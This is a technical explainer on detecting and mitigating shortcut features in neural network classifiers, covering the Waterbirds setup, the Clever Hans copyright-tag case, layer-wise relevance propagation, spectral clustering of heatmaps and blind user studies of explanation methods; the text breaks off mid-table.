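# Detecting and mitigating shortcut features in neural networks

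## What a shortcut is, and why finding one differs from preventing one

A neural network classifier learns its task from labelled examples. To teach it to recognise cows, training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on a large collection of photographs. The network can learn any pattern that helps it match the labels, even one that has nothing to do with cows. Most photographed cows stand on grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that classify cows well on pasture but fail when the cow stands on a beach. The grass is a shortcut, which is a cue that the model relies on even though it isn't part of the intended task. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do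 arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

The buyer of a finished model wants to know whether it relies on a shortcut, while a developer about to train a model wants to prevent it from learning one. These are separate problems because they require different information, and in some cases detection is possible even when prevention is not.

### Spurious correlation, core feature, shortcut

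*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines shortcuts relative to a task, which is to predict a target, such as "waterbird" or "landbird", from the features of an input. The features relevant to solving the task in the intended way, which much of the literature calls core features, are in this case the bird's own characteristics. A spurious correlation is a correlation between the target and any other input feature. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Spurious correlations depend on the data and the task, so they can exist before anyone has trained a model, whereas a shortcut is a property of a model.

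Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If someone wants to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background becomes a core feature and the shape of the bird a spurious one. So no procedure can tell a shortcut from a legitimate cue by examining only the data and the model. Either a person must judge the cue, or the method must assume something about shortcuts, for instance that they are easier to learn than core features.

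Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish shortcuts that come from real correlations in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds live near water, so even a perfect sample of the world would contain that correlation. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures comes from how the data were collected, and more careful collection would remove it.

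Geirhos and colleagues instead define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data, drawn from the same source as the training data, but fails on data that differ systematically. Steinmann and colleagues' definition does not require this failure, so a model that identifies birds by their backgrounds has a shortcut even if every bird it is ever given appears in its expected surroundings.

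There is also disagreement about whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. The definition in Ye and colleagues requires the same spurious attribute to occur with more than one class, so some examples must break the pattern. Responding to an earlier version of that survey, Steinmann and colleagues argue that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. They seem to be right, because a background that matches the label in every photograph is still not part of the bird. This is also the hardest case for anyone training a model.

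### Correlated, encoded, used

People often confuse three claims about a cue. The first is that the cue correlates with the label, which anyone can check by counting examples. The second is that the model encodes the cue, meaning that one can read the cue from the model's internal activity, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the cue from that activity. The third, which is the one that matters for shortcuts, is that the model uses the cue, meaning that changing the cue changes the model's answers.

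Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, put the last of these formally. A classifier f uses a feature M if

P(f | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values m₁ and m₂, where "do" means that someone sets the feature to that value and does not merely observe it. Their proof that a readable feature may go unused takes two lines. Let the internal activity consist of two independent numbers, M and Z, and let the classifier answer with the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly, and no change to M ever alters an answer.

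Trained networks show the same gap. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses (chance is 50%). Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When they trained the same kind of network on the full data but started from random word vectors, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

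That experiment shows that a network can encode information its task does not need. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read. Their image model was trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the activity at positions that contained a shape. Yet the model's answer stayed the same when the researchers replaced that activity with activity from an image with a different count. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same kind of swap could change the answer. This is one small model on a synthetic task, tested with 20 pairs of images, but one counterexample is enough to show that being decodable does not guarantee being used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many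 probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions in the activity, and that their accuracy does not show which direction, if any, the model uses.

Detecting the background in a bird classifier's features with a probe does not show that the classifier uses it as a shortcut, and detecting the bird does not rule out a shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on images made of two small pictures, one above the other. The top picture was easy to classify (the digit 0 or 1). The bottom one was harder (the digit 7 or 9, or a coat or dress) and was the core feature, the one meant to determine the label. When the top digit agreed with the label in every training image, the networks relied on it alone, and they got every answer wrong on at least one kind of image whose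 halves disagreed. Yet the networks still encoded the bottom picture, since a simple classifier fitted to their last-layer features could identify it with high accuracy.

### A thousand birds

An example shows why training tends to produce shortcuts. In a set of 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, 95% show the bird against the expected background. Images with the same class and background form a group, so there are four groups. The correlation between class and background fails in two of them, called the minority groups. A model that uses only the background would classify 95% of the images correctly, while a model that uses only the bird would be right 93% of the time, whatever the background.

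| | Images | Background reader | Bird reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 93% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 93% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 93% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 93% |
| Accuracy over all images | 1,000 | 95% | 93% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 93% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 93% |

Standard training minimises the average loss over the examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four groups, in the order of the table, the quantity to minimise is

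0.475·L₁ + 0.025·L₂ + 0.475·L₃ + 0.025·L₄.

The minority groups together make up 5% of the examples. The background reader makes 50 errors and the bird reader makes 70, so the background reader ranks higher. An ordinary test set has the same proportions, so it gives the same ranking and does not reveal the mistake. Average group accuracy, which counts each group equally, and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, both reverse the ranking. Both measures require someone to record the background of every test image as a group label.

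In this example, if each cue gives only a yes or no, a network that reads both can do no better than follow the background every time. The two cues give different answers on about 113 of the 1,000 images, and on average the background is right on 66.5 of those and the bird on 46.5. Following the bird instead on some images helps only if its shape gives graded evidence, clear in some photographs and doubtful in others.

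If the correlation rises to 100%, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the minority groups are empty. A model that can identify the birds perfectly would then score 100% using either the bird or the background, both on the training images and on any test set drawn the same way. Giving more weight to the minority groups has no effect because they contain no images.

Geirhos and colleagues built a small example of this situation. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. Shape and location both solve the task, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. The training data could not have shown it that shape was the intended rule. That information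 has to come from outside the data, through a few added photographs of waterbirds on land, an outline drawn around each bird, or a choice of architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

A tester with two frozen models, whose weights stay fixed during testing, has an easier task than the developer. The developer must choose between rules that fit the training data equally well, but training has already determined which rule each of the tester's models uses. The tester can cut out a waterbird, paste it onto a forest background and run both models on the result. The model that relies on the background changes its answer, while the model that relies on the bird does not. In this idealised case, one such edited image, called a counterfactual, is enough to tell the models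 apart, and the tester never needs to see the training data.

The tester's advantage has limits, because someone has to think of changing the background and the edit has to be clean. Kirichenko and colleagues note that blacking out the top digit in their stacked pictures does not fully remove the cue. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank area resembles a 1 more closely. With natural images, a plain replacement can still be informative. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificially combined backgrounds, they trained a model with background and bird type 100% correlated. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94% when they replaced every background with grey.

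### Why networks settle on the available cue

Networks take shortcuts even when the data favour the core feature, so the shortcut in the 95% example cannot be explained only as a rational response to the data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square of varying sizes, and the colour of each shape was a separate, imperfect clue to the label. A standard image network relied too heavily on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Backgrounds in bird photographs may have the same advantage, since they usually cover more of the image than the bird does.

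For a simplified two-layer network they also derive how the two properties trade off. The output is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is the feature's scale in the input, their measure of availability, and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. By this formula a cue that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about 24% larger. The derivation uses several approximations, so the figure is only indicative. A network without nonlinear units shows no such bias.

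A network adopts a shortcut partly because it learns the shortcut faster. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses an approximation in which the remaining error along each direction in the data shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t the training time and λ a strength specific to that direction. Directions shared by large clusters of similar examples have a large λ. When 95% of the examples follow the shortcut, the shortcut defines those clusters, so the network fits it first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports the same order on coloured digits, where the network learned colour early and the digit only later. Smaller training batches reduced the bias towards the shortcut.

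Availability depends on the network as well as on the picture. Lim and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs on data in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network relied on the shortcut when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animal when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that already includes cats and dogs. Pretraining does not always prevent shortcuts. In the same study, a pretrained network trained to recognise blond hair in portraits found it in 83% of blonde women but only 40% of blond men. Pretraining seems to help when it has already made the core feature easy to extract.

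### Detection, prevention and repair

Methods for dealing with shortcuts therefore differ in what they are allowed to change. Detection takes the model as given and establishes that it relies on a shortcut, and which one. Mitigation reduces that reliance, either by preventing it during training or by repairing the model afterwards.

| | Stays fixed | May change | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
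| Detection | The trained model | The inputs and the tests | A correct verdict on whether the model uses a particular cue |
| Prevention | The intended task | The training data, the loss, the training procedure | A new model that does well in every group, including those where the correlation fails |
| Repair | Most of the trained model | Some of its weights, often only the last layer | The same, starting from the model at hand |

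In practice, work on shortcuts can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. A poor score in a minority group is only a warning sign, since the group may be hard for some other reason. A heatmap shows how much each part of an input contributed to the output, but someone still has to judge whether that part belongs to the task. A developer can also raise worst-group accuracy with better-balanced data without learning what the old model relied on. Steinmann and colleagues nevertheless treat detection as the natural first step, because many mitigation methods require the shortcut to be identified in advance.

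Repair also depends on what the network encodes. Kirichenko and colleagues keep everything below the last layer and refit that layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold, which amounts to logistic regression on the existing features. This can work only if those features include the core feature. They usually did in the images that stacked a digit above a second picture. The exception was when the lower half showed a car or a truck, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1, and the top digit matched the label in every training image. In that case the researchers could no longer decode the core feature from the network with high accuracy, so a new last layer had little information about it to use.

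## A horse classifier that read a copyright tag: grouping explanations to find a shortcut

Swapping the background behind a bird is a useful test only if someone already suspects the background. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines a cue that had gone unnoticed for years, a copyright tag in the corner of some horse photographs. The paper's method computes an explanation for every image and sorts the explanations into groups, so a person can judge a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

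The Clever Hans of the paper's title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out each answer with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and only 2 of 35 when he could not, because he relied on small changes in the questioner's posture and face to know when to stop.

### The tag in the corner

The horse photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 images showing 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets carry a tag from the same online picture collection.

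The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, not a neural network. This older design computes statistics of small patches, separately for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and feeds them to a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a publicly available neural network pretrained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC pictures. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures of a class above all others. On horses, the Fisher vector model scored 80.45% and the neural network 81.60%. On birds they scored 45.90% and 80.77%, and on dogs 42.28% and 76.17%. In hindsight, the older model did suspiciously well on horses, but a tester comparing scores would probably have investigated birds and dogs, where the models differ most, rather than horses.

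### Passing the score back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. It takes the output score, for instance the score for "horse", and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Suppose unit j has already received an amount of relevance Rⱼ. When the model computed its answer, each unit i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ to unit j, which is the activity of i times the weight of the connection. Unit i now receives the same proportion of Rⱼ, and adds up what it receives from all the units it feeds:

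Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

For example, let input x₁ = 1 mean the tag is present and x₂ = 2 be the strength of the horse's outline. Two hidden units compute A = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ and B = x₁ + 1.5x₂, and the output score is A + 0.5B. Both hidden units equal 4, so the score is 6.

| | Relevance to pass on | Share to the tag | Share to the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 4 | 3/4, which is 3 | 1/4, which is 1 |
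| Unit B | 2 | 1/4, which is 0.5 | 3/4, which is 1.5 |
| Total | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The total stays at 6 because the shares of each unit add up to one, so every unit passes on exactly what it received. (Some practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which loses a little relevance.) Conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible, as Bach and colleagues point out. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would also preserve the total, but no pixel could then count as evidence against the answer.

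An older technique, sensitivity analysis, measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input. For a linear model, it returns the squared weight. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that this value does not depend on whether the feature is in the picture. In the example, if someone cropped out the tag, its sensitivity would stay high while its relevance would drop to zero.

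Cropping out the tag also lowers the score from 6 to 2.5, a fall equal to the tag's relevance. The two match exactly because the example is linear. Many image networks contain units that pass on only their largest input, and Lapuschkin and colleagues assign all of such a unit's relevance to that input. If the tag supplies 5 and the outline 4.9, the tag gets all the relevance, though deleting it would lower the unit's output by only 0.1. A heatmap therefore suggests what a model uses, but confirming it requires changing the image.

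### From heatmaps to groups

Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, and a person can easily overlook a pattern that appears in one picture out of five. Spectral Relevance Analysis, the grouping method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, first computes a heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks it to a 20 × 20 grid. (Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.) It then links each heatmap to its log n nearest neighbours, the heatmaps whose values differ least from its own, where n is the number of images.

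These links form a graph. Let W be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The graph's Laplacian is L = D − W. Its use for finding groups comes from an identity: if a vector v gives every heatmap i a number vᵢ, then

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs.

The sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have equal numbers. If the graph has several unconnected groups, each group can have its own number, and L has one zero eigenvalue per group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are close to zero. These are followed by a jump, called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the number of groups.

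For example, six heatmaps might form two groups of three, with every pair inside a group linked and a single link between the groups. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are then 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, so the largest jump comes after the second. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), and the signs of its entries separate the two groups. With more groups, a standard clustering algorithm sorts the heatmaps by their entries in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. (For the photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled Laplacian that allows comparisons between classes of different size.) A person then looks at a few heatmaps from each cluster and decides whether the highlighted feature belongs to the task.

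The Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps fell into four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. In the other two, it lay on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves, or on the neural network's heatmaps, the eigenvalues indicated a single dense cluster. The tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmaps of a model that relies on it.

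Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse clusters show that the method can recover a known shortcut. Their aeroplane result is stronger evidence because it revealed a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected the heatmaps of all 20 classes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the photograph's edge. In aeroplane pictures, this mostly produces plain blue strips. The eigenvalues for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps, and one cluster contained heatmaps with relevance on the strips. When the researchers filled the strips in other ways, random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky-blue strips raised it on pictures that contained no aeroplane. The network used the strips, though it did not depend mainly on them.

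Clustering works less well for a shortcut that the model uses on nearly every image, because there is no second strategy to separate it from. This is probably why the Fisher vector model's reliance on plain background in the upper half of aeroplane pictures was much less apparent in the eigenvalues.

### Removing the tag and adding it

To confirm that the classifier used the tag, the researchers edited it out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's answer did not change. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. The second edit is more convincing because it shows that the tag was enough to produce the answer without a horse in the picture, while erasing the tag might have disturbed the model in some unintended way.

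Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector model detected a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it, while the tag made little difference to the neural network. The same comparison is misleading for hurdles. Both models detected horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees and none on the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, so comparing accuracy cannot separate the effect of the hurdle from that of the pose.

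Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to their design. The Fisher vector model keeps separate statistics for separate parts of the image, so the linear classifier can easily put a large weight on one region. The neural network also had the benefit of pretraining on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses, much as pretraining on cats and dogs helped in Lim and colleagues' experiment. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

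### Models trained without labels

Many image systems now build on a model that someone else trained without class labels. Such a model turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, and developers train small classifiers on these representations for their own tasks. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in the shared models themselves. These have no "horse" score to pass back, so the researchers explained the similarity between two images, computed as the dot product of their representations Φ(x) and Φ(x′):

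Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′)

For each number k in the representation, the method propagates relevance back to both images and multiplies the two heatmaps, then adds up the products over all k. This gives a value for every pair of patches, one from each image, and the highest values show which patches make the two images similar.

One case was a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, built on PubMedCLIP. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, with further training on radiology images. All the positive scans came from a mixed collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from a US National Institutes of Health archive that held no COVID-19 cases. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier got every archive scan right, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%. It wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub scans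 as positive, which is about ten errors, as the test set had only 25 such scans. Explanations for pairs of positive scans showed that their similarity came from written annotations on both images. The text is a plausible cause of these errors, though the GitHub scans are also more varied than the archive's.

Kauffmann and colleagues ran more direct tests with photographs from ImageNet. In CLIP's representation, two pictures of garbage trucks were similar because of a written logo in the lower left corner. For pictures of fish, the similarity in CLIP and two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, came from people in the picture and hardly at all from the fish. The researchers trained classifiers on each representation to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, then tested them on truck pictures with a logo added to every image, and on fish pictures that all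 contained people, with the classes rebalanced.

| Accuracy | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo was added to the images, like the tag on the car, and it substantially affected only CLIP, the one model whose explanations had highlighted text. The fish result is weaker evidence because pictures with people may be harder, and the model trained with labels also lost two points.

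Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn similar representations for two crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre appears in most crops.

They also examined detectors of manufacturing defects, which learn only from pictures of intact products and flag whatever differs from them. One simple detector measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between a new picture and the nearest training pictures. It reached an F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, of 0.92 on five kinds of product. Part of the relevance fell on the background, without an obvious pattern. The researchers divided the relevance by spatial frequency and found that it came mostly from very fine detail. When they switched to a higher-quality method of shrinking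 the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported many such effects in detectors of this kind.

A shortcut in a shared model can reach every system built on it, because a classifier trained on top receives only the representation Φ(x). If two images have the same representation, no such classifier can tell them apart, and if the representation describes people in detail and fish poorly, every fish classifier is limited by that poor description. The representation did retain some information about fish, since the classifiers still identified most of them. Where the core feature survives, a developer could refit the last layer on balanced data, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, but would need to know about the shortcut and repeat the work for every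 task. According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the researchers' Berlin institute, PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, and the X-ray classifier then inherited it from PubMedCLIP.

Kauffmann and colleagues therefore prefer to repair the shared model. In CLIP, they removed the channels of an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures did not fall. For the defect detector, they blurred the input, which brought the F1 score under the new shrinking method to 0.93. Removing text channels would presumably harm any task that depends on text.

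### What the method needed

Relevance propagation requires the model's weights and activations. Anyone who can compute the model's gradients has access to both, but a customer who can only submit pictures and receive answers does not.

It also mattered that only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. If all of them had, there would have been no untagged horses for comparison, and the tag might not have formed its own clusters. The tester does not need to know in advance which pictures contain the cue, but the collection must include enough pictures with it and enough without it. In a later comparison in Berlin, the clustering failed when few pictures contained the cue.

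The tag was easy to separate because it sat near the bottom edge, away from most of the animal, and produced a compact spot in the heatmap. The fine detail in the defect pictures had no such location, and the researchers saw its role only when they explained the score by frequency. A cue on the object itself is even harder to separate. If a model recognises cats by their dark fur, the relevance falls on the cat, so the heatmap looks normal.

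Finally, someone who knows the task has to judge the clusters. Blind tests are needed to establish whether people can recognise a shortcut in heatmaps when nobody has named it. Even experts can disagree about whether a clearly visible feature is a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues treat relevance on the horse and its rider as the ordinary way to recognise a horse, but *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), which reports the watermark effect on photographs from the same benchmark, counts the rider as a Clever Hans effect too.

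## Blind tests: can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody has named?

People found the copyright tag and the padding in the aeroplane pictures by studying heatmaps, but these cases don't show how often people miss a shortcut, because nobody knows what other shortcuts those classifiers had. Estimating that requires models with a known shortcut and users who have not heard about it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays and does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image.

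### Building models with a known shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty images in the hand X-rays. The cue was a small tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

Such a cue becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it, so they checked each trained model f. They took images that had no cue and that the model did not assign to the chosen class c, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to c:

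score = P( f(x with cue) = c | f(x) ≠ c )

They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if the score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if the score stayed below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Pasting the copyright tag onto a sports car gives the same kind of evidence. A model counted as normal may still have another shortcut that nobody planted.

### Three kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues tested four heatmap methods, all derived from the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To compute a concept activation vector, the user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and a set of random images. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the model's activity in one layer. The concept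 activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept.

So far this is a probe, which shows only that the model encodes the concept. To estimate whether the concept affects the answer, the method computes how the score h for a class changes when the activity moves a small step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. For example, let v = (0.8, 0.6), and let the gradients for three images be (1, 0), (−0.5, 1) and (−1, 0.5). Their dot products with v are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Only the signs count, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets the highest possible score. Even a meaningless set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images,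 and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

A step along v changes the model's activity, not the image. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared TCAV scores with the effect of masking the concept in the image. Across three networks and two datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.32, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The paper proposes a rival method that also works by masking, so this test favours that method, but the low correlations are still a reason to confirm a TCAV result by editing images.

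The remaining kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on the model's answer to a test image x. It estimates how the loss ℓ on x would change if training gave more weight to an example z:

I(x, z) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the top-ranked examples for a tagged X-ray all carry the tag, the user has a clue that the model may rely on it. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed it for a linear model trained to imitate the network.

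### Sensitivity and false alarms

To score the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges over the four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Image contains the cue | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model and a map of the cue's location | Yes | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
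| Shortcut model and normal model | No | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut model and normal model | Yes | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal model and a map of the cue's location | Yes | 0.46–0.61 | |

The first row shows sensitivity when the user already has images with the cue. The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well but the blur poorly, and sensitivity for blur did not exceed 0.35 on any of the three datasets.

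The last row measures false alarms. The heatmaps of normal models also highlighted the tag, although adding the tag hardly ever changed those models' answers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive signals, was the most sensitive to the tag (0.81) and the most prone to false alarms (0.61). Earlier work had found that heatmaps of this type barely depend on the weights in the network's upper layers, so they may outline any conspicuous shape, regardless of how the model uses it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 heatmap methods on images with a planted patch that caused a wrong answer. Most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector.

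False alarms matter more when shortcuts are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a shortcut, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the others. It flags 8 models correctly and 18 wrongly, so less than a third of its alarms are correct.

The second row, which represents a user who has only images without the cue, is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this user, yet for three of the four methods the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar. The shortcut may not be the reason, since two normal models that start from different random weights can also produce different heatmaps. The user also usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with. A heatmap also cannot highlight something that is not in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch. When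 it misclassified a sheep without the patch, the heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the user supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished the models that relied on them from normal ones. For blur, the method failed even with the right concept. When the user tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test could not distinguish the shortcut models from normal ones. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts, so the user would not have to guess the shortcut. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and did not work for stripes or blur.

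The rankings of training examples had a different weakness. When the model relied on the cue, the top-ranked examples for a test image with the cue included more images that also had it. But they also included more images from the correct class, which a user could easily take as a sign that the model was sound.

### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups heard about possible spurious cues beforehand. The table gives the median ratings.

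| Participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: normal model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Top training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No method led the uninformed group to reject the shortcut model. Their median rating fell from 4 to 3 with heatmaps and with TCAV, so these explanations may have caused some unease, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much. Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Informed participants who saw TCAV scores or only predictions also gave the normal model a lower median rating (3 instead of 4), so a warning may make people suspicious of sound models too.

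Even choosing between two named candidates can be difficult. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the network relied more on the picture or the caption. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

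### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different kinds of explanation. They replaced the user with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, each starting from different random weights. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged from a single explanation whether one of the other 60 models relied on the cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, where 50% is chance.

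The name comes from information theory. For the best possible classifier, the average loss in bits is 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of model. D is 0 if both kinds produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if no explanation could come from both. Real classifiers seldom get close enough to this loss, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

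They used computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image.

| Pictures and explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
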